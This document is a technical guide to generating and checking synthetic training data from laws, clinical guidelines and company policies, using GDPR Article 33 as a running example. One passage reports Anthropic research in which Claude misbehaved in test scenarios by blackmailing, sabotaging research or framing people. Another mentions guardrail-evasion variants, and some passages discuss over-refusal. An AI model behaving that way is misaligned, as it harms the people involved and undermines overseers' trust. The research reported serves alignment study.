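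The third change is useful for legal examples too. Clients' emails contain irrelevant facts and mistaken beliefs, such as "I know we have 30 days to report this". A generator restricted to the statute will tend to write tidy questions in which every fact matters. The developer should apply the statute-only rule to the answer and allow errors in the question, as long as the answer corrects them.

### Paraphrases and articles

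Abonizio and colleagues wanted documents for continued pre-training, so they relied less on questions. They prompted a generator to reword the guideline and reorder its information while keeping all the clinical content. A second prompt was for an explanatory article in the style of Wikipedia that kept the important numbers. A third was for questions ranging from broad clinical topics to specific doses, with step-by-step reasoning in the answers.

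They gave each prompt to four models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-nano, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-235B) and took ten outputs from each model for every guideline. They wrote question-answer documents only for the 89 guidelines in the training half, to keep the test fair. The corpus therefore consisted of:

- 178 guidelines × 4 generators × 10 outputs = 7,120 paraphrases
- 178 × 4 × 10 = 7,120 articles
- 89 × 4 × 10 = 3,560 question-answer documents

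These 17,800 documents make up the corpus, which totals about 70 million tokens, 13 times the length of the shortened guidelines. Using several models to write them adds variety because the models differ in wording and in the details they include. Varying the format and varying the generating model both improved the trained model's scores.

However, the generated documents average about 3,900 tokens, while the shortened guidelines they are based on average about 30,000. Even if the paraphrases accounted for all 70 million tokens, they would average less than 10,000 each. A typical paraphrase therefore can't keep all the clinical content, whatever the prompt requires. Together, the 40 paraphrases of each guideline cover all of it only if they happen to keep different parts, and an exception deep in the text could be missing from every one. Splitting the guidelines at their headings would help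 here too.

Document length also varies by generator. When the team used Qwen2.5-14B, the model they were training, to write its own documents, these averaged only 1,594 tokens. The team concluded that such short texts inevitably left out specific doses, monitoring intervals and inclusion criteria. Qwen3-235B's documents averaged 4,551 tokens, but the training run limited every sequence to 4,096, which cut off the ends of some documents.

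Paraphrasing can also change the strength of a recommendation. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence generally uses "offer" for a strong recommendation and "consider" for a weaker one. A generator that replaces "offer" with "consider" weakens the advice, even if every drug name and number is right. A developer can reduce this risk by listing the words that express duty or strength and telling the generator to keep them.

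### True and false versions of a rule

Abonizio and colleagues use ten true-or-false statements per guideline, arranged in five pairs. Each pair has a true statement and a false version that changes one detail. Since half the statements are false, a model that always answers "true" scores only 50%.

A pair based on Article 33 might read:

- True: "The 72-hour period for notifying the supervisory authority starts when the controller becomes aware of the breach."
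- False: "The 72-hour period for notifying the supervisory authority starts when the breach occurs."

A model that merely associates data breaches with 72 hours can't tell these apart. The format therefore suits details that people often confuse, but the generator must ensure the altered version is false. For example, if it changes an adult dose to the dose for patients with kidney disease and the statement doesn't specify the kind of patient, both versions may be correct.

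Each false statement also needs a response that labels it as false. If a developer put these statements into a continued pre-training corpus without labels, the model would learn them like any other sentence. In supervised fine-tuning, the response should also give the correct detail, because the word "false" alone doesn't show when the 72 hours begin.

### When a second model writes the answer

In the German pipeline, the generator writes the question and answer together, with the statute in its context. The MeditronFO generator also writes its rationale with the guideline in its context, but the trained model learns from a later response by the answering model, which only has to reach the same answer letter as the generator.

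That response is grounded only if the answering model also has the guideline. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues describe the attempts and the matching of letters but don't mention supplying the guideline at this step. Their results suggest that the model was working from memory. It failed to reach the expected letter in eight attempts on 8.2% of the guideline cases and 8.4% of the exam questions from existing datasets, which have no guideline attached. Access to the guideline should have made the first figure noticeably lower, although the two sets may differ in difficulty and in how many of their answer keys are wrong. The answering prompt in the project's code would show whether the model had the guideline, and anyone reusing the dataset should check it before treating the explanations as grounded.

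If the answering model did not see the guideline, only its answer letter is grounded, and its explanation comes from memory. For example, a multiple-choice question might describe a firm that notices a data breach the moment it happens, at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, and ask for the deadline for reporting it where feasible. The answering model correctly chooses 9 a.m. on Friday, but explains that the 72 hours run from the breach rather than from when the firm noticed it. The example passes because the letter matches the key. A model trained on it learns to count the 72 hours from the wrong event, and will give a wrong deadline whenever a firm discovers a breach some time after it happens.

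Abonizio and colleagues avoided this problem in a supervised fine-tuning experiment. For each of 890 true-or-false statements, they gave GPT-5.2 the source guideline and asked for a verdict and an explanation. The explanations may still be wrong, but the model had the relevant text when it wrote them.

Separating the two tasks helps because a generator that writes both the question and the answer knows the intended answer and may not notice that its question is ambiguous. The developer may also want a different model's style or reasoning in the responses. Giving the answering model the source text, but not the generator's answer, keeps these advantages because the model has to work out the answer itself and can base its explanation on the text. The developer removes the source text from the prompt before training, so that the trained model learns to answer from the question alone.

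### Keeping or dropping the citation

A response written this way may contain phrases such as "the guideline above recommends". Once the developer has removed the guideline, these phrases refer to nothing, and a model trained on them may mention documents that the user never supplied. The MeditronFO ban on mentioning the guideline in the rationale would prevent this, but it also rules out a citation that gives the guideline's name, publisher and year, which would still make sense without the text. A narrower instruction could ban references to "the text above" and allow citations by name.

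The citation that Bashir and colleagues require suits law, where readers expect to see the basis for a claim and can look it up. It also helps experts check the examples. However, they ask only for the law and section number in their four graded prompts, while in their simpler prompt they also ask for subsections and letters. The finer citation is better for a long provision such as Article 33, which has five paragraphs, because an amendment may change only one of them.

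In medicine, naming the source can also prevent apparent contradictions. If guidelines from two countries recommend different treatments for the same condition, examples without citations teach the model two incompatible answers. If the examples name the publishers, each answer can be an accurate report of what its publisher recommends.

The main argument for dropping citations is that they can make an answer stiff. A patient who asks whether to take a tablet with food probably doesn't want the title of a guideline, and a doctor explaining a diagnosis usually talks about the symptoms. An incorrect citation from the trained model can also make a wrong answer look authoritative.

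The need to update examples when a rule changes is a weaker reason to put citations in the response, because the stored provenance records already show which examples depend on a provision. Citations in the text are a useful backup if someone copies the dataset without those records, but they need correcting whenever a legislature renumbers a cited section, even if the rule itself is unchanged.

For legal examples, it makes sense to keep the full citation, including the paragraph number. Clinical examples can name the publisher and year where recommendations differ, and otherwise leave them out. For both, the developer can store the citation in its own field and have a program add it to the response. The same example can then appear with or without a citation. If the provisions are renumbered, the developer can correct the field and rebuild the affected responses.

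## Writing examples that teach a model to follow a policy

The formats described so far mostly teach a model to tell people what a rule requires. A developer may also want the model to obey the rule while it works, or to judge whether someone else has obeyed it. Each purpose needs its own examples, even when they all come from one provision. Article 33 of the GDPR could supply the following:

| Purpose | Prompt | Desired response |
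|---|---|---|
| State the rule | When does the 72-hour period for reporting a breach begin? | When the controller becomes aware of the breach. |
| Act on it | An assistant that handles a firm's security inbox reads, at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, that someone has stolen customer records and that customers are at risk. | The assistant alerts the person responsible, drafts the notification and notes 9 a.m. on Friday as the time limit. |
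| Judge compliance | A firm learned at 9 a.m. on Monday of a breach that put customers at risk. It notified the regulator on Friday and gave no reasons for the delay. | Violation. The notification came after 72 hours without reasons (Article 33(1)). |

An example that shows an assistant acting on a rule can be wrong without containing a false sentence. For instance, the assistant might politely file an email and do nothing more when the rule requires it to act. If the example shows the assistant judging compliance, its correctness depends on the verdict, which may be a single word, so a reviewer has little to compare with the source text.

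The rules in a company manual or a developer's specification can differ from what the generator learned in training. Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026), in *Granite. Trust Policy Tools*, warn that prompting a model for unsafe examples yields outputs that "reflect the generating model's alignment, not the target policy". Two of the sample policies they publish for a tourism application show how this could happen. One, for places where adults may drink, restricts only requests involving minors. The other, for places that prohibit alcohol, forbids recommending any bar or brewery. A generator with ordinary chatbot norms will probably treat a visitor's question about wine bars as harmless and answer it. That answer might look compliant, but it violates the second policy.

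### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a widely known recipe for training a model on a written policy. OpenAI used it for its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety examples.
2. Take prompts sorted by safety category and put the policy text for that category in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message.
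3. Have the model write its reasoning, with references to the policy, followed by an answer.
4. Score the results with a reviewer model that also has the policy, and drop the weak ones.
5. Delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining prompts, reasoning and answers.
6. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the same reviewer model, still with access to the policy, to score new attempts.

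The fine-tuned model has to reason about a policy that is no longer in its prompt, so it learns both the policy's content and how to apply it. According to OpenAI, earlier methods used written principles only to generate training labels, and the trained model had to infer the rules from examples.

Starting from a model without safety training should leave the generator with fewer refusal habits that could override the policy. The reviewer model is a weaker point because it both selects the examples and supplies the later reward, so any misreading affects both stages. Step 2 also relies on correct sorting, because if a question about an overdose is sorted under illegal drugs instead of self-harm, the generator will reason from the wrong section.

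OpenAI found that o1 was better than GPT-4o and other models at refusing malicious prompts and refused fewer harmless ones. But o1 differed from those models in many ways besides being trained on the policy text, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from that training.

### Teaching the reasons behind a principle

Developers' specifications have since come to rely more on the model's judgment, which makes examples harder to check. According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), the earlier version of Anthropic's constitution, its specification for its Claude models, concentrated on explicit principles and guardrails. In the new version, Anthropic asks for "skill, judgment, nuance, and sensitivity", so a reviewer has no definite condition to test.

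*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trains on this document. The team measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The rate was 22% at first, and fell only to 15% after fine-tuning on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. The team then generated responses under an extra instruction about ethics and transparency, which they removed before training. These responses discussed the reasons for behaving well, and the rate fell to about 3% after training on them.

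A smaller dataset worked about as well, although it looked less like the test. In this dataset, a user faces the dilemma and asks Claude for advice. The team divided the constitution into sections, and Claude wrote a request for advice and revised it. Claude then drafted an answer under a general instruction to follow the constitution. Finally, it received the relevant section and the whole conversation, and rewrote the answer to fit that section.

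Training on answers without that final rewrite gave a misalignment rate of 19%, compared with 22% originally and about 1% for the full method. The model that wrote the unrevised answers had also been told to follow the constitution, which suggests that a general instruction leaves much of the generator's usual behaviour in place. However, the final step added both the section's exact text and a second draft, and the experiment didn't test their effects separately. A developer could do so by running the rewrite once with the section and once without it.

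The team also found that a reviewer can apply the wrong norms. They got worse results when they selected scenario responses with the preference model from their ordinary training than when they used a language model instructed to look for the specific misbehaviour. They concluded that the preference model was poor at identifying appropriate behaviour in these situations.

Generated documents taught models the content of the constitution better than the same material in chat format. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to behave better on the blackmail test. In one experiment, adding fictional stories about well-behaved AI to a large set of such documents helped reduce the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

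Training examples based on a regulation can also teach the reasons for its rules, but the writer needs a source for those reasons. The GDPR's recitals, the numbered explanations before its articles, discuss the harm a breach can cause if it isn't dealt with in time. A generator that is given only Article 33 would have to invent the purpose of its reporting deadline.

OpenAI has moved in the same direction with its Model Spec, which it calls its "formal framework for model behavior" (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The October 2026 update is meant to help models use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). It organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also removes much of the detailed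 style guidance (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text and that it was exploring training methods to help them internalise the principles.

The examples in a specification are a natural starting point for generating more, so their difficulty matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and give no guidance on hard cases. Such examples are also poor evidence that a pipeline follows the specification, because a generator could answer them correctly from its own norms without using the specification.

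### Sorting a manual's rules by type

Company manuals are usually more concrete, but they can be long. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, note that the instructions for a commercial agent can reach about 50,000 tokens. They wanted to train the manual into the model and leave only a short identifier in the prompt. Their method, category-aware policy continued pre-training, has a language model sort the rules by type and write suitable data for each. An airline's manual might yield:

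| Type of rule | Example | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | A standard checked bag may weigh up to 23 kg. | Paraphrases and question-answer pairs |
| Behavioural | Confirm the details with the customer before changing a booking. | The same, plus demonstrations of an agent doing so |
| Conditional | The number of free bags depends on the cabin and the customer's membership level. | The same, plus many simulated cases with different customers and bookings |

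The team divides conditional rules into simple and complex and focuses the simulations on the complex ones. For the baggage rule, the generator could sample a customer and a reservation, then work out how many bags the customer must pay for and what they cost. After continued pre-training on this material, the team uses supervised fine-tuning to train the model on worked examples that show an agent's reasoning, actions and results.

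To test the method, the team built artificial manuals with conditions nested one, two or three levels deep. The table gives the share of tasks that Qwen-3-32B completed.

| Depth of conditions | Manual in the prompt | Fine-tuning only, 10,000 examples | With policy pre-training, 10,000 | Fine-tuning only, 30,000 examples | With policy pre-training, 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 55% | 72% | 78% | 80% |
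| 2 | 62% | 23% | 46% | 42% | 57% |
| 3 | 53% | 17% | 39% | 36% | 47% |

The paper's headline gains of "up to 41% and 22%" are differences in percentage points between fine-tuning with and without the policy pre-training. The 22-point gain is the largest at the deepest level, from 17% to 39% with 10,000 worked examples. The 41-point gain is for scarce data and appears to come from the simplest manuals with 1,000 worked examples, where fine-tuning alone completed 3% of tasks. Putting the manual in the prompt still worked best for this model. The older Qwen-2.5-32B scored only 1% with the deepest manual in its prompt, but 85% after the full training.

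A separate test measured whether the trained Qwen-3-32B could answer questions about the manual. It scored 59 out of 100 after training on 1,000 worked examples and 13 after 30,000, compared with 76 when the manual was in the prompt. Over the same range, its task completion at the deepest level rose from 16% to 47%, so its ability to state the rules declined as it improved at carrying out the procedures. A developer who wants both abilities should test both, and may need to keep question-answer pairs in the final stage of training.

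The generator's own norms could have little influence on the worked examples, because the program that built each artificial manual also supplied the correct actions. Real manuals don't come with such a program, although a developer can write one for rules about fees, dates and limits. The language model that sorted the rules and wrote the simulated cases could still misread the rules, and the team suggests an optional human check of the sorting.

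On τ-Bench, an existing set of customer-service tasks, the model completed 28.7% of tasks after the full training and 27.0% with the policy in its prompt. These percentages fit 33 and 31 tasks out of 115, so the gain is probably two tasks in a single run. The clearer benefit is the shorter prompt, which reduced the input by 34.8%.

### Turning a regulation into violations

A model needs examples of both compliance and violation to learn to tell them apart. Padhi, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment from Unstructured Text*, created both kinds from IBM's 46-page business conduct guidelines. For each passage that expressed a value or policy, a generator wrote a question, an answer faithful to the passage and an answer that contradicted it. The team then trained a model to prefer the faithful answer. This preference training added little to ordinary fine-tuning. The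 model's average win rate against the other methods rose from 0.603 to 0.615, well within the reported margin of error, possibly because a flat contradiction of a conduct code is easy to reject without knowing the code.

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to more than 150 policy documents, including the EU AI Act and the GDPR. A software agent collected the documents and followed their cross-references. GPT-4o then extracted candidate rules and grouped them, which left more than 1,000 rules in over 400 risk categories. The resulting dataset, PolyGuard, tests guardrail models, which screen requests and replies for violations, but the same steps could produce training data.

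For each rule, a model with little or no safety training wrote content that violated it. A second prompt produced a compliant example on the same topic, with the intent reversed. The team turned both into statements, questions, instructions and conversations, and added versions designed to mislead a guardrail.

A less restricted generator is less likely to refuse the task or quietly soften the violation. That removes one source of unfaithful labels, but the generator can still misread the GDPR. Reversing the intent also produces pairs that a classifier can tell apart by looking for bad intentions. For example, a pair made from Article 33 might contrast a request to hide a breach from the regulator with a request to draft the notification. The classifier would learn nothing from this pair about a well-meaning firm that doesn't know the rule and reports on the fifth day without giving reasons.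 For regulations, it would be better to follow the Brazilian true-or-false pairs and change one legally relevant fact, such as the day of the report.

Kang and colleagues tested 19 guardrails using the F1 score, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that were correct. On the GDPR examples, scores ranged from 0 to 81.7 out of 100. Llama Guard 4, from Meta, scored 62.1 on messaging platforms' rules but 6.0 on the GDPR and 5.3 on the AI Act. The two low scores may be because the model learned a general idea of harm that leaves out legal duties, or because some of the examples are not clear violations. The scores don't show which explanation is right, but a lawyer could tell by reading a sample of the examples.

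### IBM's lists of permitted and forbidden content

Baracaldo and colleagues make the policy explicit before they generate anything. For each risk, a policy file lists what a reply may and cannot contain. It also gives the type of response, such as an explicit refusal or a polite redirection, and a version number. Lawyers can edit the file without programming. In a small trial, five specialists and an approver reduced 102 draft policies to 80, partly by merging duplicates. Three other legal experts wrote a policy from scratch, copying the file into Word to do so.

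A template converts the file into a prompt, and the generator writes requests that invite a violation. A program removes near-duplicates. Granite Guardian, IBM's guardrail model, then keeps only the requests it classifies as unsafe under the policy. The generator uses the list of permitted content to write replies to these requests, and Guardian keeps the replies it classifies as safe.

The first filter, which used the policy, showed that open models had trouble writing real violations for some risks, as the team had warned. An earlier version of the pipeline, which didn't use the policy, had labeled harmless requests as violations without any warning. To address the shortage of real violations, the team gave the generator more seed examples.

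The second filter is less informative. A blunt refusal contains nothing forbidden, so it could pass even where the policy calls for a friendly redirection to non-alcoholic options. A developer should check the response type separately. The pipeline also pairs safe replies only with forbidden requests, so the trained model may learn to refuse the whole subject unless the developer adds permitted requests, such as an adult's question about a brewery where drinking is legal. Baracaldo and colleagues report successfully training models on the data but give no compliance scores, so the benefit of the filters is unmeasured.

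### Debating the label

In *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026), a program first picks a label at random, compliant or violating, together with an aspect of the rule to vary. GPT-5-mini then writes a borderline case meant to fit that label. An "advocate" model always defends the label, while two judge models assess the case separately over up to two rounds. If both judges agree with the label, the case enters the training set. Otherwise, GPT-5-mini revises the case using their objections, and the program discards it if repeated revisions fail.

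One rule required a chatbot to send a set message when a user repeated or rephrased the same question three times. The generator wrote a case meant to fall outside the rule, in which the user asks whether adding selections to a combined bet raises the payout, whether adding them lowers it, and whether removing them lowers it. The judges disagreed about whether these were rephrasings, and in the second round they swapped verdicts. The revised case replaces one of the questions with an unrelated one about cashing out. This makes the label clear, but the case no longer tests whether opposite questions count as rephrasings. The rule doesn't settle that, and a developer could send such disputes to whoever wrote the policy instead of revising the case to avoid them.

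On human-annotated test cases, a model trained on examples checked by debate was right 85% of the time, compared with 58% for unchecked examples and 53% for examples that a single model wrote, criticised and revised. The test sets were designed to have balanced labels, so the two lower figures are close to what guessing would achieve.

However, GPT-5-mini played every role, so agreement is weak evidence, as in MeditronFO. The results on detecting health advice give some sign of a shared misreading. GPT-5-mini agreed with the verified labels on 94% of generated cases but only 73% of human-annotated ones. The small model trained on GPT-5-mini's examples did better than its teacher, scoring 99% and 89%, which counts in favour of the method. But both models did worse on the human-annotated cases. This may be because GPT-5-mini's idea of health advice differs from the annotators', or because the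 human-annotated texts are harder.

### Choosing the policy and testing its effect

A developer with many policies must also attach the right one to each case. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose a policy before judging an agent's actions, using more than 20,000 generated records of agents at work. Reinforcement learning raised the share of cases in which the model's selection included the right policy from about 94.4% to 98.5%. But the team generated the records and their safety labels first, then organised the policies around them, refining a policy if it didn't cover a record. They filtered out unsupported labels, and the training rewards were based on the chosen policy and the verdict but not the explanation. This is a reasonable way to build a consistent safety library, but it is unsuitable for a statute because a developer can't amend the law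 to match the generator's labels.

None of these pipelines directly measures how often a label comes from the generator's norms instead of the policy. A developer could measure this by generating each answer or verdict three times: with the real policy, with no policy, and with a version that reverses the relevant rule. IBM's two alcohol policies are nearly a real and reversed pair. If a visitor's question about wine bars gets the same friendly answer under both, the policy text isn't affecting the answer. If a verdict is the same with the real policy and with none, it may still be correct, but it isn't evidence that the generator used the policy.

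The most useful cases to show an expert are those where the real policy changes the verdict, because the generator would have answered differently by default. The expert still has to read the rule, since the generator can change its verdict even when it has misread the policy. General checks that the source text supports an example can help catch these misreadings. Examples that follow a reversed version of the policy must stay out of the training set, or the model will learn the opposite of the real policy.

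## Checking examples against the source automatically

Automatic checks vary widely in how much computation they need. Looking up a citation in the stored records takes a fraction of a second and needs no language model, while having a model answer the same question eight times may take more computation than writing the question did. Running the quick checks first leaves fewer examples for the ones that need more computation.

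### Matching citations, numbers and quotations

If a developer stores each provision as a separate record, a program can look up every citation in an answer. Article 33 of the GDPR has five paragraphs, so a citation to Article 33(7) must be wrong. In grounded generation, the program can also check that the cited provision was one the generator received.

The program can also extract the numbers from an answer and look for them in the source text. An answer that sets the limit at 48 hours fails because that number doesn't occur in Article 33. But a correct answer would also fail if it said "three days" or gave a calculated deadline such as 9 a.m. on Friday, so a missing number is a reason to review an example rather than delete it. An answer that counts the 72 hours from the wrong event would still pass.

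Checking quotations takes more work but reveals more. The developer asks the generator to attach a word-for-word quotation to each claim, and a program searches for it in the source text. Before training, the developer removes the quotations from the response and stores them with the provenance record, so that an expert can see which sentence of the source to read.

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well models support their claims with quotations from a source. They wrote 222 questions from 74 subsections of four American guidelines on blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of heart disease. Fourteen models received the same retrieved sections and had to answer in two or three short sentences, with a quotation after each claim. A program accepted quotations that matched the source exactly or differed only in formatting, and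 quotations with an ellipsis if the pieces appeared in the right order. A reviewer model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then judged whether the quotations alone supported everything in the claim.

| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims the quotation fully supports | Supported after a further search of the same sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
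| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

A genuine quotation is thus weak evidence that a claim is supported. In one example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about low-dose aspirin, "started from 12 weeks' gestation". The quotation covered the aspirin and the dose but not the starting week. Additions like this made up 347 of the model's 401 shortfalls. In another 40, the claim stated the recommendation more strongly than the quotation did, and in nine it applied the recommendation to more patients. Those 49 are more worrying in a training set than the additions, which may still be true and appear elsewhere in the guideline.

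The last column suggests that many of the additions do. For claims with unsupported additions, the reviewer model searched the sections the answering model had read and tried to copy out the missing support. A program confirmed that each copied passage was in the source, but only the reviewer model judged whether the passage supported the claim, so these figures may be too high.

When Zhang and colleagues changed their prompt from asking for a short quotation to asking for one that supports every point in the claim, the share of quoted claims with full support rose by an average of 11.3 percentage points. Claude Opus 5's quotations fully supported 59% of its claims under 25 words, but only 28% of those with 35 words or more. A developer should ask for short sentences and allow several quotations for each.

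Two of the paper's authors labelled 70 claims without seeing the reviewer model's verdicts. Neither downgraded any of the 30 claims that the model had passed as fully supported, and wherever their labels differed from the model's verdicts, the verdicts were stricter. Being too strict is the safer error for a filter, although a sample of 30 can't rule out a false-pass rate of nearly 10%.

Quotations from statutes need tighter rules. A quotation from Article 33(1) could stop before "unless" or skip the exception with an ellipsis and still count as genuine. The developer can prevent this by banning ellipses and requiring the whole sentence. The answer may still leave out the exception, but whoever checks the answer will see the exception in the quotation.

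### Replacing invented statutes

When a citation fails the lookup, the developer can discard the example or try to repair it. Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025) repaired citations in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*. They took real questions from a Chinese legal dataset whose existing answers were uninformative and cited no statutes, and had GPT-4-turbo write new answers from memory. They then extracted each statute cited, searched a database for the real statute closest in meaning, and had GPT-4-turbo revise the answer to fit it. This produced 12,149 question-answer pairs.

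The method relies on models remembering roughly what a statute provides even when they get its number or wording wrong. To test it, the team picked 100 hard questions for which existing models could not cite all the right statutes. Three models answered them, a program replaced the statutes, and three lawyers judged whether each replacement was correct. The success rate was 84% for GPT-4o, 83% for the small GLM4 Chat 9B and 74% for Llama 3.1 405B. (The paper's description of the experiment names GPT-4-turbo where its table of results has GPT-4o.)

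These questions were harder than most in the dataset. Three lawyers also assessed 100 examples and rated fewer than 4% as low quality, a label that covered wrong provisions, unhelpful advice and examples of no practical use. Hu and colleagues explain the difference by noting that models cite some statutes correctly, and that a language model checked whether a cited statute was relevant before the program replaced it.

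A failed repair is harder to detect than the original mistake, because a simple lookup catches an invented article but not a real one that doesn't govern the question. On the hard questions, 16% to 26% of the replacements were wrong. Developers who use this method should mark every repaired example and have a lawyer read a sample of them separately.

It is simpler to avoid the problem by starting from a real provision, as the team did for another 3,883 pairs. GPT-4-turbo wrote a question about a provision and then answered it with the provision in its context. However, the prompt also told it to add other relevant information if the provision didn't fully answer the question. This allows unsupported claims again, so it would be better to remove that instruction before reusing the prompt.

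### The entailment filter in ObliQA

An entailment model can roughly estimate whether a sentence follows from a provision, which lookups can't determine. For each pair of texts, it gives probabilities of entailment, contradiction and neutrality that add up to one. The model is usually small enough to check thousands of pairs with little compute.

Gokhan and colleagues used such a model to decide which passages to keep with each ObliQA question. They kept a passage if the model gave entailment a higher probability than contradiction, even if neutral was the most probable relation, and dropped it otherwise.

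When neutral has the highest probability, the closer of the other two is the larger one, so in all cases the filter keeps a passage if entailment is more probable than contradiction. It keeps a passage with 2% entailment, 1% contradiction and 97% neutral, even though these scores indicate almost no connection between the passage and the question. Requiring a minimum entailment probability would prevent this.

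Experts from the Abu Dhabi regulator later judged 87% of a sample of the dataset's passages to be relevant. They saw only passages the filter had kept, so their judgments don't show how many useful ones it had removed.

### Scoring support and completeness together

Entailment models are better suited to answers than to questions, because an answer consists of statements. Gokhan and colleagues built a score for this, the Regulatory Passage Answer Stability Score (RePASs). It has three terms:

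- E, for entailment, measures support. The program compares each sentence of the answer with each sentence of the source text, keeps the highest entailment probability for each answer sentence, and averages these.
- C, for contradiction, works the same way with the highest contradiction probabilities.
- O, for obligation coverage, measures completeness. A classifier picks out the source sentences that impose an obligation. An obligation counts as covered if at least one answer sentence entails it with a probability above 0.7, and O is the share of obligations covered.

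The final score is (E − C + O + 1) / 3, which always falls between 0 and 1. The team calculated it for answers written by the regulator's experts and, on a different set of questions, for answers that GPT-4 wrote from passages found by keyword search.

| Answers | E | C | O | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.7639 | 0.3336 | 1.0000 | 0.8101 |
| GPT-4 | 0.308 | 0.123 | 0.214 | 0.466 |

The experts' score is (0.7639 − 0.3336 + 1.0000 + 1) / 3 = 0.8101. GPT-4's score is worse than it looks, because an answer with zero on all three terms, such as one on an unrelated subject, still scores 0.33.

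The experts' contradiction score is almost three times GPT-4's, and the paper doesn't explain why. Mistakes by the experts are an unlikely cause, since their answers seem to repeat the obligations almost in full. Their answers had a recall of 1.0 on ROUGE, a measure of shared wording, as expected if they contained the obligations word for word.

The more likely cause is the way the program calculates C. It compares sentences in isolation and keeps the worst result, so a long source text gives every answer sentence many chances of a false alarm. Regulations make this worse, because a rule and its exception conflict when read separately. For example, one sentence in a rulebook might require firms to report every breach, while another exempts minor ones. An answer that correctly mentions the exemption contradicts the first sentence, so it can get a worse C than an answer that leaves the exemption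 out. The entailment model behind E and C is also very small. Someone who wants to use the score could test these explanations by reading the sentence pairs with the highest contradiction probabilities.

### An Article 33 answer without its exception

Suppose the source text is Article 33(1) and a generator writes: "You must notify the authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. If you notify later, you must give reasons." The answer leaves out the exception for breaches that are unlikely to put people at risk.

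E should be low for the first sentence, because the source text does not impose that duty for every breach. But an entailment model may give the sentence a high E because almost all the words match, and C will probably be low for the same reason.

O will be 1.0 for the faulty answer even if the model makes no mistake, because the program checks whether the answer entails the obligation. Removing an exception makes a rule broader, and the broader rule still entails the original. For example, a duty to report all breaches includes the duty to report risky ones. If E were 0.95 and C 0.05, the faulty answer would score 0.97, well above the experts' scores.

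If the source text were all of Article 33, O would fall, but it would fall by the same amount for a correct short answer that included the exception. O can detect missing duties but not missing exceptions. Where the exceptions have their own paragraph, as in Article 34(3), the classifier should skip them because they don't impose an obligation.

A developer can test for a missing exception more directly by giving a model the generated answer without the source text and asking about a case the exception covers, such as a lost laptop that was securely encrypted. If the model replies that the firm must report the loss, the generated answer has left out the exception. Someone has to list the exceptions first, but the same list works for every example made from the provision.

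### Raising the score without improving the answer

An answer that pastes in all the obligation sentences would get an O close to 1 and a high E, even if it didn't address the question. If the experts' answers repeated the obligations word for word, they benefited from this too. RePASs is therefore a poor target for a generator, which could raise its score by copying.

*A Hybrid Approach to Information Retrieval and Answer Generation for Regulatory Texts* (Rayo, de la Rosa and Garrido, 2025) describes an entry for a 2025 competition based on ObliQA. Three models were tested with the same retrieval system. The oldest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored 0.57, compared with 0.44 for GPT-4o mini and 0.37 for Llama 3.1. GPT-3.5 Turbo may have stayed closer to the wording of the passages, although the paper doesn't show that it copied them.

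Rayo and colleagues then used the three answers with the highest RePAS as examples in the prompt. This steers the model towards whatever qualities raise the score. In the example they publish, the answer gives a figure of 52 percent, but the passage beside it contains no number. The number may have been lost from the passage in typesetting or text extraction. Either way, a simple number check would have flagged this high-scoring example.

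### What the German reviewer removed

A reviewer model can consider the question and read the whole provision, which an entailment model comparing isolated sentences can't do. Bashir and colleagues had GPT-4 review the question-answer pairs made from each German provision, up to five at a time, and answer yes or no for each pair with a one-sentence reason. They told it to reject pairs with vague questions, pairs whose answers went beyond the provision, and near-duplicates of other pairs in the batch.

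| Level | Before review | After review | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, questions about the provision | 12,048 | 9,993 | 17% |
| 2, client's wording | 12,194 | 8,986 | 26% |
| 3, scenarios | 7,094 | 4,485 | 37% |
| 4, several provisions | 441 | 441 | 0% |
| Total | 31,777 | 23,905 | 25% |

The reviewer removed the largest share of pairs at Level 3. The team says that rejections are concentrated at Levels 1 and 2, where repetitive questions are most common, but that is true only of the totals, because those levels had the most pairs. Scenarios leave more room for invented facts and unstated conditions, so the reviewer may have been catching real errors at Level 3. The team doesn't break down the reasons for rejection, although its prompt asked for a reason with every verdict. A developer who stores the reasons can count them, and can first remove near-duplicates with a program that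 needs less compute, so that the reviewer's rejections mostly concern accuracy.

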